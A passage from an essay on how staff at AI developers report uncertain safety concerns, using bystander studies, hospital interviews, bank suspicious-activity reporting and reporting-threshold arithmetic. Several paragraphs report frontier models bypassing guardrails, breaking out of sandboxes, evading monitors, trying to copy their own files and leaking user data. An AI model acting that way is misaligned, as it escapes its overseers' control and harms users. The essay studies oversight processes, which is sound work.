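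The students who stayed put told Latané and Darley afterwards that they had decided the smoke wasn't a fire, so they weren't hiding alarm. They thought it might be steam or vapor from the air conditioning, and two suggested a "truth gas" meant to make them answer the questionnaire honestly. Smoke from a vent is ambiguous, so each student looked at the others to judge how worried to be. They were all trying to look calm as they did this, and each took the others' calm as evidence that nothing was wrong.

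In a companion experiment from the same year, students heard someone apparently having a seizure over an intercom. Of those who thought they were the only listener, 85% reported it before the victim's microphone cut out, compared with 31% of those who thought four others were listening. The students couldn't see each other's reactions, so they couldn't have been misled by others appearing calm. Darley and Latané concluded instead that each felt less responsible because someone else might be dealing with it.

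Both effects could easily occur at an AI developer. Suppose thirty people can see a page of test results on which one number looks odd. Each notices that nobody has commented on it and reasons that the evaluation team, who know far more, would have said something if it mattered. That inference is sensible if the evaluation team has looked at the number, but if everyone is waiting for someone more expert to react, the lack of comment is no evidence that the number is fine. People who are unsure are the most tempted to reason this way, since someone who knows the number is wrong doesn't need reassurance.

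Colleagues in real workplaces know one another and have weeks to compare notes, unlike the students in the experiments, who sat with strangers and had only minutes. Yet about three-quarters of the people in Milliken and colleagues' study who had kept quiet about an issue said that others also knew about it and were uncomfortable raising it. Talking among themselves had evidently not been enough to bring the issue to a boss.

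This kind of silence is also hard to count. *Walking the Plank*, a paper on experiments about speaking up for safety, distinguishes people who actively withhold a concern from people who say nothing because they have none. The students in the smoky room began with a concern but talked themselves out of it, so they would probably have answered "no" if a survey had asked whether they had kept any safety concerns to themselves.

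### How hospital staff decide what is worth saying

Hospitals provide some of the closest evidence on gray-area concerns, because their staff see ambiguous signs of serious harm and work in technical hierarchies. Between 2014 and 2016, researchers interviewed 165 people (108 frontline staff and 57 leaders or senior managers) at three academic hospitals in two high-income countries. Several papers report on these interviews. The two most relevant here draw on the same people, so their agreement shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

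Dixon-Woods, Aveling and colleagues (2022), in *What counts as a voiceable concern in decisions about speaking out*, asked how healthcare staff come to see something as worth raising. To be "voiceable", a situation has to strike someone both as a concern and as one they could or should raise themselves. Staff had little trouble judging obvious and immediate dangers to a patient, but they struggled with patterns of small mishaps and with things that had not gone wrong yet.

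One person at the second hospital watched a doctor insert a chest drain, a tube that removes air or fluid from around the lungs. The observer had seen this done before and knew that it hurt, but had never seen a patient in so much pain. The doctor didn't stop. The observer wondered whether the doctor was doing it wrong, but said nothing because they had never put in a chest drain themselves. The contrast with earlier cases was good evidence, but the observer lacked the expertise to interpret it and treated that as a reason to keep quiet when it could have been a reason to ask.

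More evidence does not always help people speak up, because they also need to feel entitled to judge. A nurse at the same hospital watched a doctor syringe a patient's ears while the patient repeatedly said it hurt and asked the doctor to stop. The doctor blamed the wax. The nurse worried about the doctor's technique but found it very hard to challenge someone who seemed to think doctors know better. A policy specialist at an AI company who doubts a researcher's reading of a test result is in much the same position.

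An employee at the first hospital, by contrast, did report a concern. A laboratory result had arrived two days late. The result was normal and nobody was harmed, but the employee reasoned that the next late result might not be normal. The possible harm was speculative, as it is in most gray-area concerns. But the delay was a fact, anyone could see why it mattered, and it didn't obviously make anyone look incompetent. One example can't prove much, but it suggests that people can tolerate a lot of uncertainty about harm as long as they are sure of what they saw.

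The lack of a culprit probably helped, because staff generally found it easier to raise problems with systems, such as software or the ordering of tests, than with a person's conduct. The leaked test questions should therefore be easier to raise than the ten-day test that ended on day six, because somebody decided to stop that test, while the questions may have leaked by accident.

People also asked themselves whether they could forgive what they had seen. One interviewee knew of a procedure that a trainee had done incorrectly and nobody had reported. The trainee was still learning, and the mistake hadn't harmed the patient. Another described being tempted to excuse colleagues because they were exhausted from working a hundred hours. Staff were more forgiving of a lapse that looked like a one-off. This is humane, but someone who has seen only one lapse can't know whether there were others.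 An employee at an AI developer could just as easily excuse a team that cut a test short under deadline pressure, unaware that the team had done the same at the last two launches.

Finally, people stop noticing what happens all the time. A clinician who had moved to the first hospital was struck that the process for requesting and obtaining blood for transfusion was looser there than elsewhere, but told a senior colleague that after a while you just accept it. In another case, someone complained to a nursing team leader about a doctor's behavior and was told that the doctor was simply like that. If safety tests regularly end early at an AI company, the longest-serving staff will be least likely to find it odd. New hires will notice, but they are also the most likely to doubt themselves and to feel that they lack the standing to speak.

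Dixon-Woods and colleagues doubt that a written list of criteria would solve this. They think staff need a shared understanding of what counts as a concern and a vocabulary for describing it, which they could develop by discussing examples. That seems right for AI developers too, because someone whose team has already discussed what to do about a test that ends early doesn't have to work it out alone during a launch.

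### How a formal channel can raise the bar

Staff at all three hospitals could report problems through online incident reports, surveys and regular meetings to review deaths and complications, and leaders were keen to hear from them. One executive told every new employee that they could always bring a concern in person. But both leaders and frontline staff believed that a lot of relevant information never reached management.

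*Making soft intelligence hard* (Martin, Aveling and colleagues, 2018) argues that the formal channels were part of the reason people kept uncertain concerns to themselves. "Soft intelligence" here means the impressions and half-formed suspicions of people close to the work. Managers wanted to turn a suspicion into hard evidence before acting on it. A medical director said that when a receptionist says something wasn't right and might happen again, the almost universal response is to tell the receptionist to fill out an incident report.

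From then on, the concern goes through a formal process. A manager writes down the receptionist's account, checks the wording, and then asks the other person for their side. Staff may bring a representative, and a colleague under suspicion may respond by alleging bullying. Managers want documents because without them it is one person's word against another's. Managers have good reasons for these steps, since a colleague shouldn't suffer for one person's hunch, and the hospital may have to defend its decision to a court or a union.

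Staff know that a report will lead to an investigation, so they raise their own standard of proof before making one. One health professional began keeping a log of a colleague's actions, with dates and times. An administrator described having to do "some real homework" before feeling comfortable. Those who couldn't gather that sort of evidence tended to say nothing. The official form may require only a brief description, but people decide whether to report based on whether they think their account would survive an investigation.

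Staff also worried about the consequences of raising a concern. A nurse didn't want to be responsible for someone getting fired. A physician who had never filed a formal concern said there could be an innocent explanation, since the ward might have been short-staffed or the order to draw blood might not have reached the right person. They wanted somebody to look into a problem, but the formal process seemed to require them to accuse someone. Managers expected a case to end with the problem fixed or the person cleared, and many of the worries were too unclear for either.

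In the meantime, people checked their suspicions with friends. Two trainee doctors at the third hospital independently noticed that the senior doctor at their clinic smelled of alcohol, and both were fairly sure that the doctor was drunk. They still discussed what to do for about three days before going to the director of their training program, which is a long time if the doctor was seeing patients. Two independent observations are much stronger evidence than most people with a gray-area concern will ever have.

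Informal checking is often useful, and Martin and colleagues found that clinicians routinely used it to deal with problems on the spot. But it can go on too long. At the same hospital, one person's colleagues talked a great deal about that person's competence, and pointed out errors along the way, before anyone took formal action. They hesitated because they knew the person's career was at stake.

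If a manager at an AI company responds to the remark over lunch by telling the listener to file a report with the hotline, the manager is doing what the medical director did. The advice is conscientious, but it could easily end the matter, because the listener has only one secondhand sentence and doesn't want to get a colleague into trouble. California's SB 53 adds to the pressure to keep quiet, because its reasonable-cause test makes it legally safer to wait for more evidence.

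Interviews alone can't show how often a formal process keeps people silent. Martin and colleagues could not verify what people did, and all three hospitals had formal channels, so there was no hospital without them for comparison. Some of the silent staff would probably have stayed silent anyway. The interviewees had also all answered an email from their department head, and the most frightened staff may not have replied. Still, many interviewees explained in their own words how the formal process put them off, and their explanation makes sense.

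The formal channels worked reasonably well for other problems. A professor at the first hospital thought staff were fairly comfortable reporting factual things, such as a wrong dose of medication. Martin and colleagues call these systems vital, but they doubt that easier forms or assurances about learning from mistakes will be enough to bring out softer concerns. Some managers had more success by making themselves available and listening without starting a process each time. One physician found difficult conversations easier after getting to know the nurses over coffee. Martin and colleagues describe the evidence for this informal approach as "hints", and it takes up a lot of a senior leader's time.

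### What employees of AI developers have described

The evidence from AI developers is much thinner. In mid-2025, AIWI reported that many of the current and former employees of frontier developers it had spoken with didn't know, understand or trust their company's reporting system. One said of the whistleblowing procedures that "it feels uncomfortable to inquire about them directly". This is understandable, because asking how to report something reveals that there may be something to report. Another expected "subtle, indirect consequences" from using official channels and thought dismissal less likely, much like the interviewees who feared a label more than losing their job.

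These statements fit the wider research well, but AIWI campaigns for better whistleblowing systems, and people who talk to it are more likely to have had trouble with the ones they have. It also didn't say how many people felt this way. The conversations took place before OpenAI's new policy and before Anthropic published its own, so some of the confusion may have cleared up since.

AIWI has since opened an anonymous survey to employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. It asks what concerns people could raise, what stops them, how they evaluate a concern, and which channels they would use. AIWI has promised a report, but no results appear to be public as of early December 2026. The results will need careful reading because respondents don't have to name their employer, and AIWI checks that they are genuine partly through how it recruits them and partly through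 trivia that only insiders should know. AIWI also promises to collect no metadata but says that it monitors metadata on how people complete the survey, which could also put off the cautious employees it most needs to hear from.

*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings*, a news report (Mousicos, October 2026), states that 82% of AI workers stay quiet about safety and attributes this to fear of damage to their reputations. The figure deserves little weight here because "AI workers" is a far wider group than the staff of frontier developers, and someone who says nothing in a meeting may still tell a manager afterwards.

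Employees of frontier developers have an unusually strong financial reason to avoid trouble. Much of their pay can come as equity that becomes theirs, or vests, over several years, and people who lose their jobs generally lose whatever hasn't vested. Anthropic has now gone public, so its staff can see on any trading day what their unvested shares are worth. The prospect of losing equity doesn't deter everyone, since Jacob Coxon gave some up when he resigned from Anthropic. No published study seems to have measured how many people it deters.

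OpenAI used to put vested equity at risk too. According to Bullock and Arnold, news broke in May 2024 that the company was pressing departing employees to sign very broad non-disparagement and non-disclosure terms or lose equity they had already earned. The terms would have barred employees from criticizing OpenAI indefinitely, even on the basis of public facts. OpenAI quickly apologized and promised not to enforce the terms, and The Information reports that the company has since removed the policy. Anthropic publicly renounced non-disparagement clauses in severance agreements in July 2024, according to the Future of Life Institute.

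OpenAI's old terms applied to departing employees, but they may have indirectly discouraged current employees from asking questions inside the company. Many of the people Milliken and colleagues interviewed had learned to stay silent from what happened to others, and employees who discover that their company was prepared to take back earned equity will expect it to treat critics harshly. OpenAI's disputed firing of three safety researchers in October 2026 could have the same effect, since an unsure colleague might reasonably keep quiet until the facts are clearer.

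The most recent testimony comes from Mills (2026), *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, which drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. According to these sources, many employees no longer believe the companies can safely release their most powerful internal models. Employees, including researchers, feared that executives would choose profits over safety, and several thought executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were. OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even at a cost, and that it had delayed pretraining for a recent model to allow more security work.

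If employees believe that executives will put profit first, they have reason to expect that a report will change nothing. But Mills's account describes active debate within both companies about whether to release stronger models, or even to train them, so it is not evidence that employees kept quiet. It also doesn't establish whether any of the sources had raised their fears through a formal channel. Some may have told a manager and the safety team before they spoke to a reporter, in which case the problem is what the company did with the concern.

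People may be less likely to keep quiet about the largest risks than about small, specific ones. Fortune quotes an Anthropic researcher's impression that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". If that is true, junior staff are right to think that senior colleagues have noticed the general danger, but they could easily be mistaken in assuming that those colleagues have also noticed an odd number in last week's test results.

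People who talk to reporters are probably more worried than their average colleague and less afraid of the consequences. Press accounts are therefore likely to exaggerate how worried staff are and understate how afraid they are to speak. They also miss the most ordinary cases, because an employee who saw a ten-day test end on day six, decided it was probably fine and moved on has nothing to tell a reporter.

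## The reporting threshold and the cost of lowering it

An employee's reporting threshold is how likely they must think a concern is real before they report it. The fears and doubts that keep people quiet all affect this threshold. A short calculation shows which influences matter most and which of them a company can control.

### A formula for the threshold

Take the engineer who suspects that test questions leaked into a model's training data, and call the engineer's estimate of the chance p. A report takes some effort, c, whether or not the suspicion is right. If it is wrong, the engineer also pays f, the extra cost of having raised a false alarm. If it is right, the company acts on the report with probability q, and the engineer values having the problem fixed at b. Costs and benefits are all in the same unit, which could be hours of the engineer's time. The average gain from reporting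 is:

p × q × b − (1 − p) × f − c

Silence counts as zero, so reporting is worthwhile when this is positive. Rearranging gives the threshold:

p > (c + f) / (q × b + f)

Suppose that at one company c is 1, f is 4, b is 20 and q is 0.5. The threshold is 5/14, or 36%. At a second company b is also 20, but c is 0.5, f is 1 and q is 0.8, so the threshold is 1.5/17, or 9%. An engineer who thinks a leak is 20% likely would report it at the second company but not at the first.

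The gap between 36% and 9% comes mostly from f and q, as changing one number at a time makes clear.

| Change at the first company | Threshold |
|---|---|
| None | 36% |
| Halve the effort (c from 1 to 0.5) | 32% |
| Cut the cost of being wrong (f from 4 to 1) | 18% |
| Raise the chance of action (q from 0.5 to 0.8) | 25% |
| Double the value of a fix (b from 20 to 40) | 21% |

These numbers are invented, and a company with a dreadful form could have a much larger c. But if being wrong is worse for the reporter than filling in the form, shortening the form won't lower the threshold much. Even if the form took no effort, the first company's threshold would still be 29%.

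The effort, c, includes any preparation people think they need. The hospital administrator who did "some real homework" before raising a concern had a high c, however short the official form was. A company can lower c by accepting a two-sentence message and having someone other than the reporter gather the evidence.

What a reporter loses by being wrong, f, depends on who learns their name and on what the report commits them to. If a dataset turns out to be clean, an engineer who asked whether anyone had checked it for leaked questions has much less to retract than one who accused the dataset team of carelessness. Reporting anonymously or stating one's uncertainty in the report can lower f.

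To raise q, the company needs a recipient with the time and expertise to check a concern and the authority to act on it. Employees also need to hear the results of reports, because they decide whether to report based on their own estimate of q, which otherwise stays low. If q falls below c/b, which is 5% at the first company, the threshold passes 100%. Even someone who is certain then has no reason to report, and reducing embarrassment makes no difference.

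The value of a fix, b, depends mostly on how serious the problem would be, but a false alarm about a more serious problem is also more embarrassing, which raises f. If only b rose tenfold, the first company's threshold would fall to about 5%, and people would probably be quick to report even faint signs of catastrophe. If f rose tenfold too, the threshold would go back up to 29%.

The formula leaves out several factors. Reporting can damage people's reputations even when they turn out to be right. If this adds a penalty of 3 whether or not the concern is correct, the first company's threshold rises to 57%. An engineer who thinks someone else is 50% likely to report the leak has only half as much to gain from reporting it, which puts the threshold at 56%. The engineer may also have better options than reporting now or never, such as waiting a day for a test result, though waiting is a bad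 idea if the launch is tonight.

People also don't have these numbers in mind, and those who assume they need solid data may never weigh the costs. The evaluator whose model tried once to copy its own files, then showed no further problems, may never find out whether the alarm was false, so in that case f depends on what colleagues believe. The formula is useful for comparing designs, but it can't predict what any one person will do.

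### What the extra reports cost the company

A lower threshold brings in more false alarms, which someone has to review. In a hypothetical example, employees at an AI developer make 1,000 unusual observations a year, of which 20 are signs of a real problem. Each report takes three hours to review.

| | High threshold | Low threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 28 | 214 |
| Real problems reported | 8 | 18 |
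| Real problems missed | 12 | 2 |
| False alarms | 20 | 196 |
| Hours of review | 84 | 642 |

Lowering the threshold adds 186 reports and 558 hours of work, and the company learns of ten more real problems, so each one costs about 56 hours to find. (Dividing all 642 hours by all 18 problems gives 36 hours, which makes the change look cheaper than it is.)

If a reviewer's hour costs $200, the company pays about $11,000 for each extra problem found. That is very little to spend on finding a disabled bioweapons filter, though too much for a mislabeled chart. *AI Agents Broke Boundaries, Costing OpenAI $500K Daily* (Cross, 2026) reports that OpenAI was spending $500,000 a day to investigate 50 petabytes of data after its agents went where they shouldn't have. The outlet is minor and the figure may be wrong, but even at a tenth of that rate, less than three days of spending would pay for all 558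 extra hours.

The time needed to find each extra problem depends heavily on how common real problems are. If only 2 of the 1,000 observations were real and employees were just as good at telling which ones were, each extra problem would take about 540 hours to find. Some concerns also take far more than three hours to check because someone has to rerun an expensive evaluation.

Reviewing reports also takes time from the reviewers' other work. If safety researchers find a serious problem in every 30 hours of their own testing, spending 56 hours on reports to find one more is a worse use of their time, unless the reports reveal things that testing can't. For example, testing the model wouldn't reveal that an earlier test was cut short on day six.

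The company should usually want a much lower threshold than its employees do. If a review costs $600 and missing a real problem costs $1 million on average, any report with more than a 0.06% chance of being real is worth reviewing. The employee's 9% threshold is 150 times higher because the employee bears the embarrassment of a false alarm and gets only part of the benefit of a real one. This calculation ignores the distress of colleagues who are wrongly suspected, and it assumes that the company has enough reviewers.

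### Suspicious activity reports

The obvious objection to lowering the reporting threshold is that the channel won't have enough capacity to review all the reports. Banks are the best-known example of this problem. American law has required them to report mere suspicions since 1996, and the authorities have complained of too many reports for about twenty years.

Banks file suspicious activity reports with the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), which makes them available to investigators. Joint guidance from FinCEN (2025) and four banking regulators restates the standard. A bank must file if a transaction involves at least $5,000 and the bank "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" that, for example, a customer is splitting up cash deposits to avoid the separate report required above $10,000. The bank doesn't need proof, and because the standard includes "reason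 to suspect", it can be at fault for failing to become suspicious. It generally has 30 days to file, or 60 if it can't identify a suspect.

Banks, casinos and other businesses filed 4.3 million of these reports in fiscal year 2022 and 4.8 million, or about 13,000 a day, in fiscal year 2025, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026).

Takáts (2011), in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*, explains how such reports can become so numerous that they carry less information. In his model, set out in a draft (Takáts, 2006), a bank pays to monitor a transaction and gets an imperfect signal of whether it is money laundering. The bank chooses whether to file a report, but it can't convey how suspicious the transaction is. The government decides how hard to investigate based only on whether there is a report. If investigators prove that an unreported transaction was laundering, the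 bank pays a fine. Reporting an innocent customer costs the bank nothing beyond the paperwork.

With very low fines, the bank doesn't monitor transactions. With moderate fines, it monitors them and reports only those that look suspicious. With high fines, it reports everything. Suppose 2% of transactions are laundering and the bank's signal is right 90% of the time. If the bank reports only transactions that look suspicious, a reported transaction has about a 16% chance of being laundering, against 0.2% for an unreported one. If it reports everything, a reported transaction has a 2% chance, the same as before the report, so the government learns nothing from it.

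A fine doesn't have to be enormous to have this effect. If a report costs $150 to file and the government would catch one in ten of the laundering cases a bank failed to report, then any fine above roughly $660,000 per missed case makes filing cheaper than not filing, even for a transaction with a 0.2% chance of being criminal. In the model, the government then prosecutes no more laundering than it would if banks reported nothing, and the monitoring and paperwork are an added expense.

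Takáts's evidence is suggestive. FinCEN's fines for failing to report grew from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. Bank reports rose by about 20,000 a year before 2001 and by about 45,000 a year afterwards, yet money laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined. In 2005 FinCEN worried that institutions were filing "regardless of whether the conduct or transaction identified is suspicious". But this is one country over a few years, and prosecutors may have had other priorities after September 2001. Takáts calls the evidence scattered and offers the policy ideas as suggestions.

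Later European research is mixed. *Attempts to Dodge Drowning in Data* (Unger and van Waarden, 2009) found that in most countries, though not the Netherlands, fear of sanctions led filers to submit more reports but of lower quality. *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) had better data for testing cause and effect. It compared Italian banks before and after on-site inspections and found that inspections led banks to file more reports, and not only low-quality ones. So pressure to report can produce useful reports as well as poor ones, at least at the level of pressure Italian banks faced.

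Banks can also report too little. Gao, Pacelli and colleagues (2024) argue in *Dirty Money* that American banks have considerable discretion over what they report, and that those under more pressure to make profits adopt laxer policies, which attract criminal customers. Even when the national total is large, some banks can therefore be reporting almost everything while others ignore suspicious activity for profit.

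The millions of reports are still useful. In fiscal year 2025, authorized users ran more than 63.9 million searches of FinCEN's data, which include suspicious activity reports and routine filings such as those on large cash transactions. Of the investigations that the criminal branch of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) opened that year, 88.6% had a filing linked to the main suspect, but only 11.7% began with one. Investigators evidently use the filings mostly to look up people who already interest them. These figures come from the government, and they don't show whether half as many reports would have been as useful. But they suggest that an excess of reports reduces their value as warnings more than their value as records to search later. Anyone reporting a gray-area concern about a launch next week needs the report to work as a warning.

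### What American regulators have changed

Since 2025, American regulators have tried to reduce defensive filing, in which a bank reports to protect itself from punishment. Under the October 2025 guidance, a transaction near the $10,000 limit is not enough by itself to require a report, and banks don't have to document a decision *not* to file. Mondaq's *FinCEN and Banking Regulators Issue New FAQs on Suspicious Activity Reports* quotes a Treasury undersecretary, Hurley, acknowledging the industry's complaint that regulators expected "an increasingly onerous level of documentation" for those decisions. If a bank has to write a long justification for not filing, filing can be quicker even when nobody is suspicious.

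In April, FinCEN (2026) proposed that once a bank has properly set up its anti-money-laundering program, regulators could take certain actions against it only for the most serious failures in running it. FinCEN concedes in the proposal that no institution can detect and report every potentially illicit transaction (JD Supra, *FinCEN's Proposed AML Regime Changes Focus on Results Not Paper*). The Federal Reserve proposed a matching rule in July. Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026) still described these rules as proposals in late October.

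These changes fit Takáts's advice to reduce the punishment for missed cases, but it is too early to know whether they work. The 4.8 million figure covers a year that ended just before the guidance came out. Banks still have reason to worry about penalties. In August 2026, FinCEN fined UBS Financial Services $125 million for willful violations, the agency's largest such penalty against a broker-dealer.

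### Why a voluntary channel produces a different flood

The threshold formula needs one more term to describe a bank. Let s be the average penalty for staying silent about a real problem. The threshold becomes:

(c + f) / (q × b + f + s)

For a bank, f is close to zero because nobody fines it for a false alarm, and b is small because the benefits of catching a launderer go mostly to other people. The threshold is therefore roughly c/s. With c at 1 and s at 100, the bank files on anything with more than a 1% chance of being criminal. The chance of action, q, barely affects this threshold, so the bank will file even if it is sure nobody will read the report.

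Even when a voluntary channel is easy to use and carries little risk, employees have reasons to be selective. At the second company, where the threshold is 9%, an employee wouldn't gain by reporting a concern they think is only 1% likely to be real. Reporting it would take time and make them look slightly foolish, and probably nothing would come of it. If that company began punishing people who failed to report, with s again at 100, the threshold would fall to 1.3%. In the invented example, 2% of odd observations are real, which is above that threshold, so an employee who knew only that an observation was odd would do best to report it.

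Overload also affects the two kinds of reporters differently. The bank keeps filing, but voluntary reports tend to decline because people give up on the channel. When reviewers fall behind, q falls. If it dropped from 0.8 to 0.2 at the second company, the threshold would rise from 9% to 30%, and many unsure employees would stop reporting. The lost reports would include some about real problems.

I expect defensive filing at an AI developer to be most likely among managers. OpenAI sensibly requires them to escalate issues promptly, but a manager who expects to be blamed for any concern they fail to pass on has good reason to forward every concern without comment. The recipient then gets many messages and can't tell which ones the manager thinks are serious and which were forwarded only to avoid blame.

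Takáts also proposed charging banks a fee for each report, to make them more selective. Copying this would be a bad mistake for a safety channel, because embarrassment already deters employees from reporting, usually too much.

This argument rests on reasoning about incentives, and the banking studies test only one side of it. They show that punishing silence can cause a flood of reports, but they aren't evidence that making it easier to speak would do the same. An open channel could still fill up with complaints about decisions that people dislike, since an angry person may enjoy sending a report and so have a negative c.

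### Tens of thousands of incidents

AI developers already have more alarming material than they can easily review, and little of it seems to come from employees' reports. On September 26, 2026, Mills reported in Axios that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which frontier models had done something outside evaluators would consider problematic. The models had bypassed guardrails, broken out of sandboxes (closed test environments), hijacked websites and tried to evade monitors.

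The total is less alarming than it sounds, but it isn't reassuring. It includes failed attempts, and some incidents come from tests in which researchers were trying to make a model misbehave. Most of the incidents had caused no known real-world harm. The companies also run at least hundreds of thousands of tests, so even a low rate of misbehavior produces many incidents. A 5% rate in 400,000 runs would give 20,000. But Mills's sources expected the total to grow, and some incidents happened outside testing. OpenAI's agents had leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users and breached an Australian government website.

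Reviewing 20,000 incidents at three hours each would take 60,000 hours, which is more than a year of full-time work for 30 people. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the company's review had "not been as fast as we would have liked". OpenAI paused training of its most capable models until it had better safeguards. Ten days before Mills's article, Fried and Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that the company was rolling out a new internal process for reporting safety issues.

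The 214 reports in the invented example would add about 1% to a pile of 20,000, so a developer can hardly argue that lowering its reporting threshold would swamp its reviewers. The more realistic danger is that the extra reports would get lost. A reviewer who has seen thousands of sandbox escapes could easily close the evaluator's report that a model tried to copy its own files, or the evaluator could just as easily decide that one more incident isn't worth reporting.

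Yet the evaluator may know something that isn't obvious from the test logs. Anthropic disclosed that its Opus 5.5 model tried to escape a sandbox in 1.5% of runs of one test, in which the model could not complete the task without escaping. The same behavior would be much more worrying in a routine test, where escaping would not help the model complete the task. Someone who ran the test can explain in a sentence which kind of test it was, which is a good reason to keep concerns written by people in a separate queue from incidents found in logs.

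### Quick first looks, merging and sampling

A quick first look is probably the best remedy for too many reports. Suppose someone spends 15 minutes on each of the 214 reports, clears three-quarters of the false alarms, and wrongly dismisses one of the 18 real problems. The first looks take about 54 hours, and full reviews of the remaining 66 reports take 198. The company finds 17 real problems in about 250 hours, down from 642. Compared with the high threshold, each extra problem found takes about 19 more hours.

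The usefulness of a quick check depends on who does it. If an employee reports a remark heard over lunch about a disabled filter, an engineer with access to the system's settings can find out in 15 minutes whether the remark is true. A compliance officer without that access can only judge whether it sounds plausible, which is a poor guide when the claim is secondhand. Quick checks also let the company reply sooner, which helps employees keep believing that reporting works.

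American law enforcement does something similar with suspicious activity reports. The IRS takes part in review teams in 94 federal court districts. These teams meet regularly to pick out the reports worth pursuing and assign them to an agency. They seized assets worth $385.4 million between fiscal years 2023 and 2025. The seizures show that people can find valuable leads among a very large number of reports, but not how many good leads the teams passed over.

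Merging duplicates helps when many reports have one cause. In the Hugging Face incident, hundreds of agents coordinated through a message board, and a reviewer who opened a case for each agent would have learned almost nothing new from the second hundred cases. A developer could likewise group sandbox escapes by the flaw that allowed them and fix each flaw once. When merging employees' reports, the recipient should record how many people noticed the problem independently, because three separate observations are better evidence than one.

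Banks have merged reports for years. In 2000 FinCEN suggested that a bank report continuing suspicious activity at least every 90 days, so that one report could cover three months of similar transactions. Over time, people came to read this suggestion as a requirement to review the customer separately after every report. The 2025 guidance clarified that no such requirement existed. A company that merges reports should therefore be clear about whether anyone still has to do a follow-up review.

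Sampling suits machine logs much better than concerns raised by employees. If 1% of 20,000 incidents are serious, a random sample of 500 has an over 99% chance of including at least one, and it will give a rough idea of how common they are. But if only one of the 20,000 is the early sign of a catastrophe, the same sample has a 97.5% chance of missing it. Fully reviewing a random one in ten of the dismissed reports is also a good way to estimate how many real problems the quick first look misses. Sampling can't replace reading what employees send in, because the engineer who worries about leaked test questions may be the only person who noticed. At 15 minutes a report, the company has time to read all 214.

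## Graded reports, from a question to a formal objection

A reviewer with 15 minutes for a report needs to know how much its author is claiming. The banks in Takáts's model can only choose whether to file a report, but AI developers can accept graded reports, in which the author states how sure they are, what response they want, or both.

### Certainty, severity and the response

People easily confuse how sure they are of a concern with how strong a response they want. An evaluator who sees a 10% chance that a model really tried to copy its own files may want the launch held until someone finds out whether it did. An engineer who is certain that a chart is mislabeled may only want someone to note it.

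Four responses would cover most concerns. The recipient can log the observation, answer a question about it, have someone independent review it, or pause the work until the review ends. A response is worth its cost if the probability that the concern is real, multiplied by the harm the response would prevent, exceeds that cost. The table uses the earlier figure of $600 for a review and an assumed cost of $500,000 for holding a launch for a day.

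| Response | Cost | Certainty needed if the problem would cost $1 million | Certainty needed if it would cost $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log it | A few dollars | Almost none | Almost none |
| Answer a question | $50 | 0.005% | 0.00005% |
| Review | $600 | 0.06% | 0.0006% |
| Pause for a day | $500,000 | 50% | 0.5% |

On these invented figures, an employee who is 20% sure of a $1 million problem should ask for a review but not a pause. One who is only 1% sure of a $100 million problem should ask for both. (The calculation assumes that the response would prevent all the harm, and a pause prevents very little unless someone uses the time to check.)

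Few employees will multiply the probability of a harm by its size, and the recipient can't do it for them unless the report gives severity and certainty separately. If the only field is "priority", the evaluator and the engineer might both write "medium". But a 10% chance of a $100 million disaster is an expected loss of $10 million, while a mislabeled chart might waste $500 of someone's time.

Likelihood and severity also change for different reasons. Checking the test software might lower the evaluator's estimate from 10% to 1%, but a model that copies itself to other machines would be just as dangerous as before. People with thin evidence may also write "probably minor" when they mean "probably nothing", and a busy reviewer will read that as a judgment about severity.

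Stating a level of certainty also makes a false alarm less embarrassing. If an engineer reports five concerns at 20% each and four turn out to be nothing, the estimates were accurate. This stops working if recipients simply deal with the most certain reports first, because employees would soon learn to exaggerate their certainty.

### When a nurse is worried

Many hospitals have a rapid response team that ward staff can call to a patient who is getting worse. Staff normally call when a measurement such as heart rate or blood oxygen crosses a set limit, but since at least the 1990s some hospitals have also accepted uncertain reports, letting nurses call simply because they are worried.

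*Nurses' worry or concern and early recognition of deteriorating patients* (Douw, Schoonhoven and colleagues, 2015) reviewed 18 studies from general wards to find out what makes nurses worry about a patient. It reduced 170 descriptions to 37 signs under ten headings. Many of the signs are specific, such as cold feet, new sweating, or a patient who can't finish a sentence. Others, such as a look in the patient's eyes, would be hard to put on a form. The last heading covers nurses who knew something was wrong but couldn't explain why.

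In seven of the 18 studies, nurses became worried before the patient's vital signs got worse, which is the main argument for letting worry count by itself. Some hospitals instead add up points for several signs, so a worried nurse there may have to wait until the measurements get worse.

Douw and colleagues also found that nurses in interviews talked about gut feelings, patients who just looked wrong, and patients who said they felt unwell. None of these three headings appeared in the studies that analyzed actual calls made out of worry. Perhaps nurses rarely call on a feeling alone, or perhaps they find a more respectable reason by the time someone writes the call down. Either way, permission to report a worry based only on a feeling may not make people comfortable doing it.

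The review can't show how often worried nurses are right, because most of the studies looked at past cases and a worry that came to nothing is easy to forget. Douw and colleagues considered it unclear whether accepting worry as a reason to call improves patient outcomes.

In a later study, *The fifth vital sign?*, Romero-Brufau, Gaines and colleagues (2019) recorded nurses' worry as it happened. Nurses on four hospital units scored their worry about each patient on a five-point scale from the start of every shift and updated the score if it changed. The study covered 31,159 patient-shifts (one patient during one shift) and 169 outcome events. The researchers concluded that nurse worry predicts deterioration within 24 hours.

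These events are rare, at about one per 184 patient-shifts, so even a good predictor produces mostly false alarms. Suppose, for illustration, that high worry scores preceded 80% of the 169 events but also occurred in 5% of the other shifts. Nurses would be right about 135 times and wrong about 1,550 times, so only 8% of their alarms would be real. A hospital can accept that if the response is a visit to examine the patient, but not if every worry sends a patient to intensive care.

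An AI developer could treat worry the same way. An evaluator who says "This run bothers me" should be able to get a second person to read the logs with them, but not to hold a launch on that basis alone.

Nurses' hunches are probably more reliable than AI evaluators' hunches, because nurses see many patients and often learn within a day whether they were right, whereas an evaluator may never find out. Developers can partly make up for this by telling evaluators what each review found.

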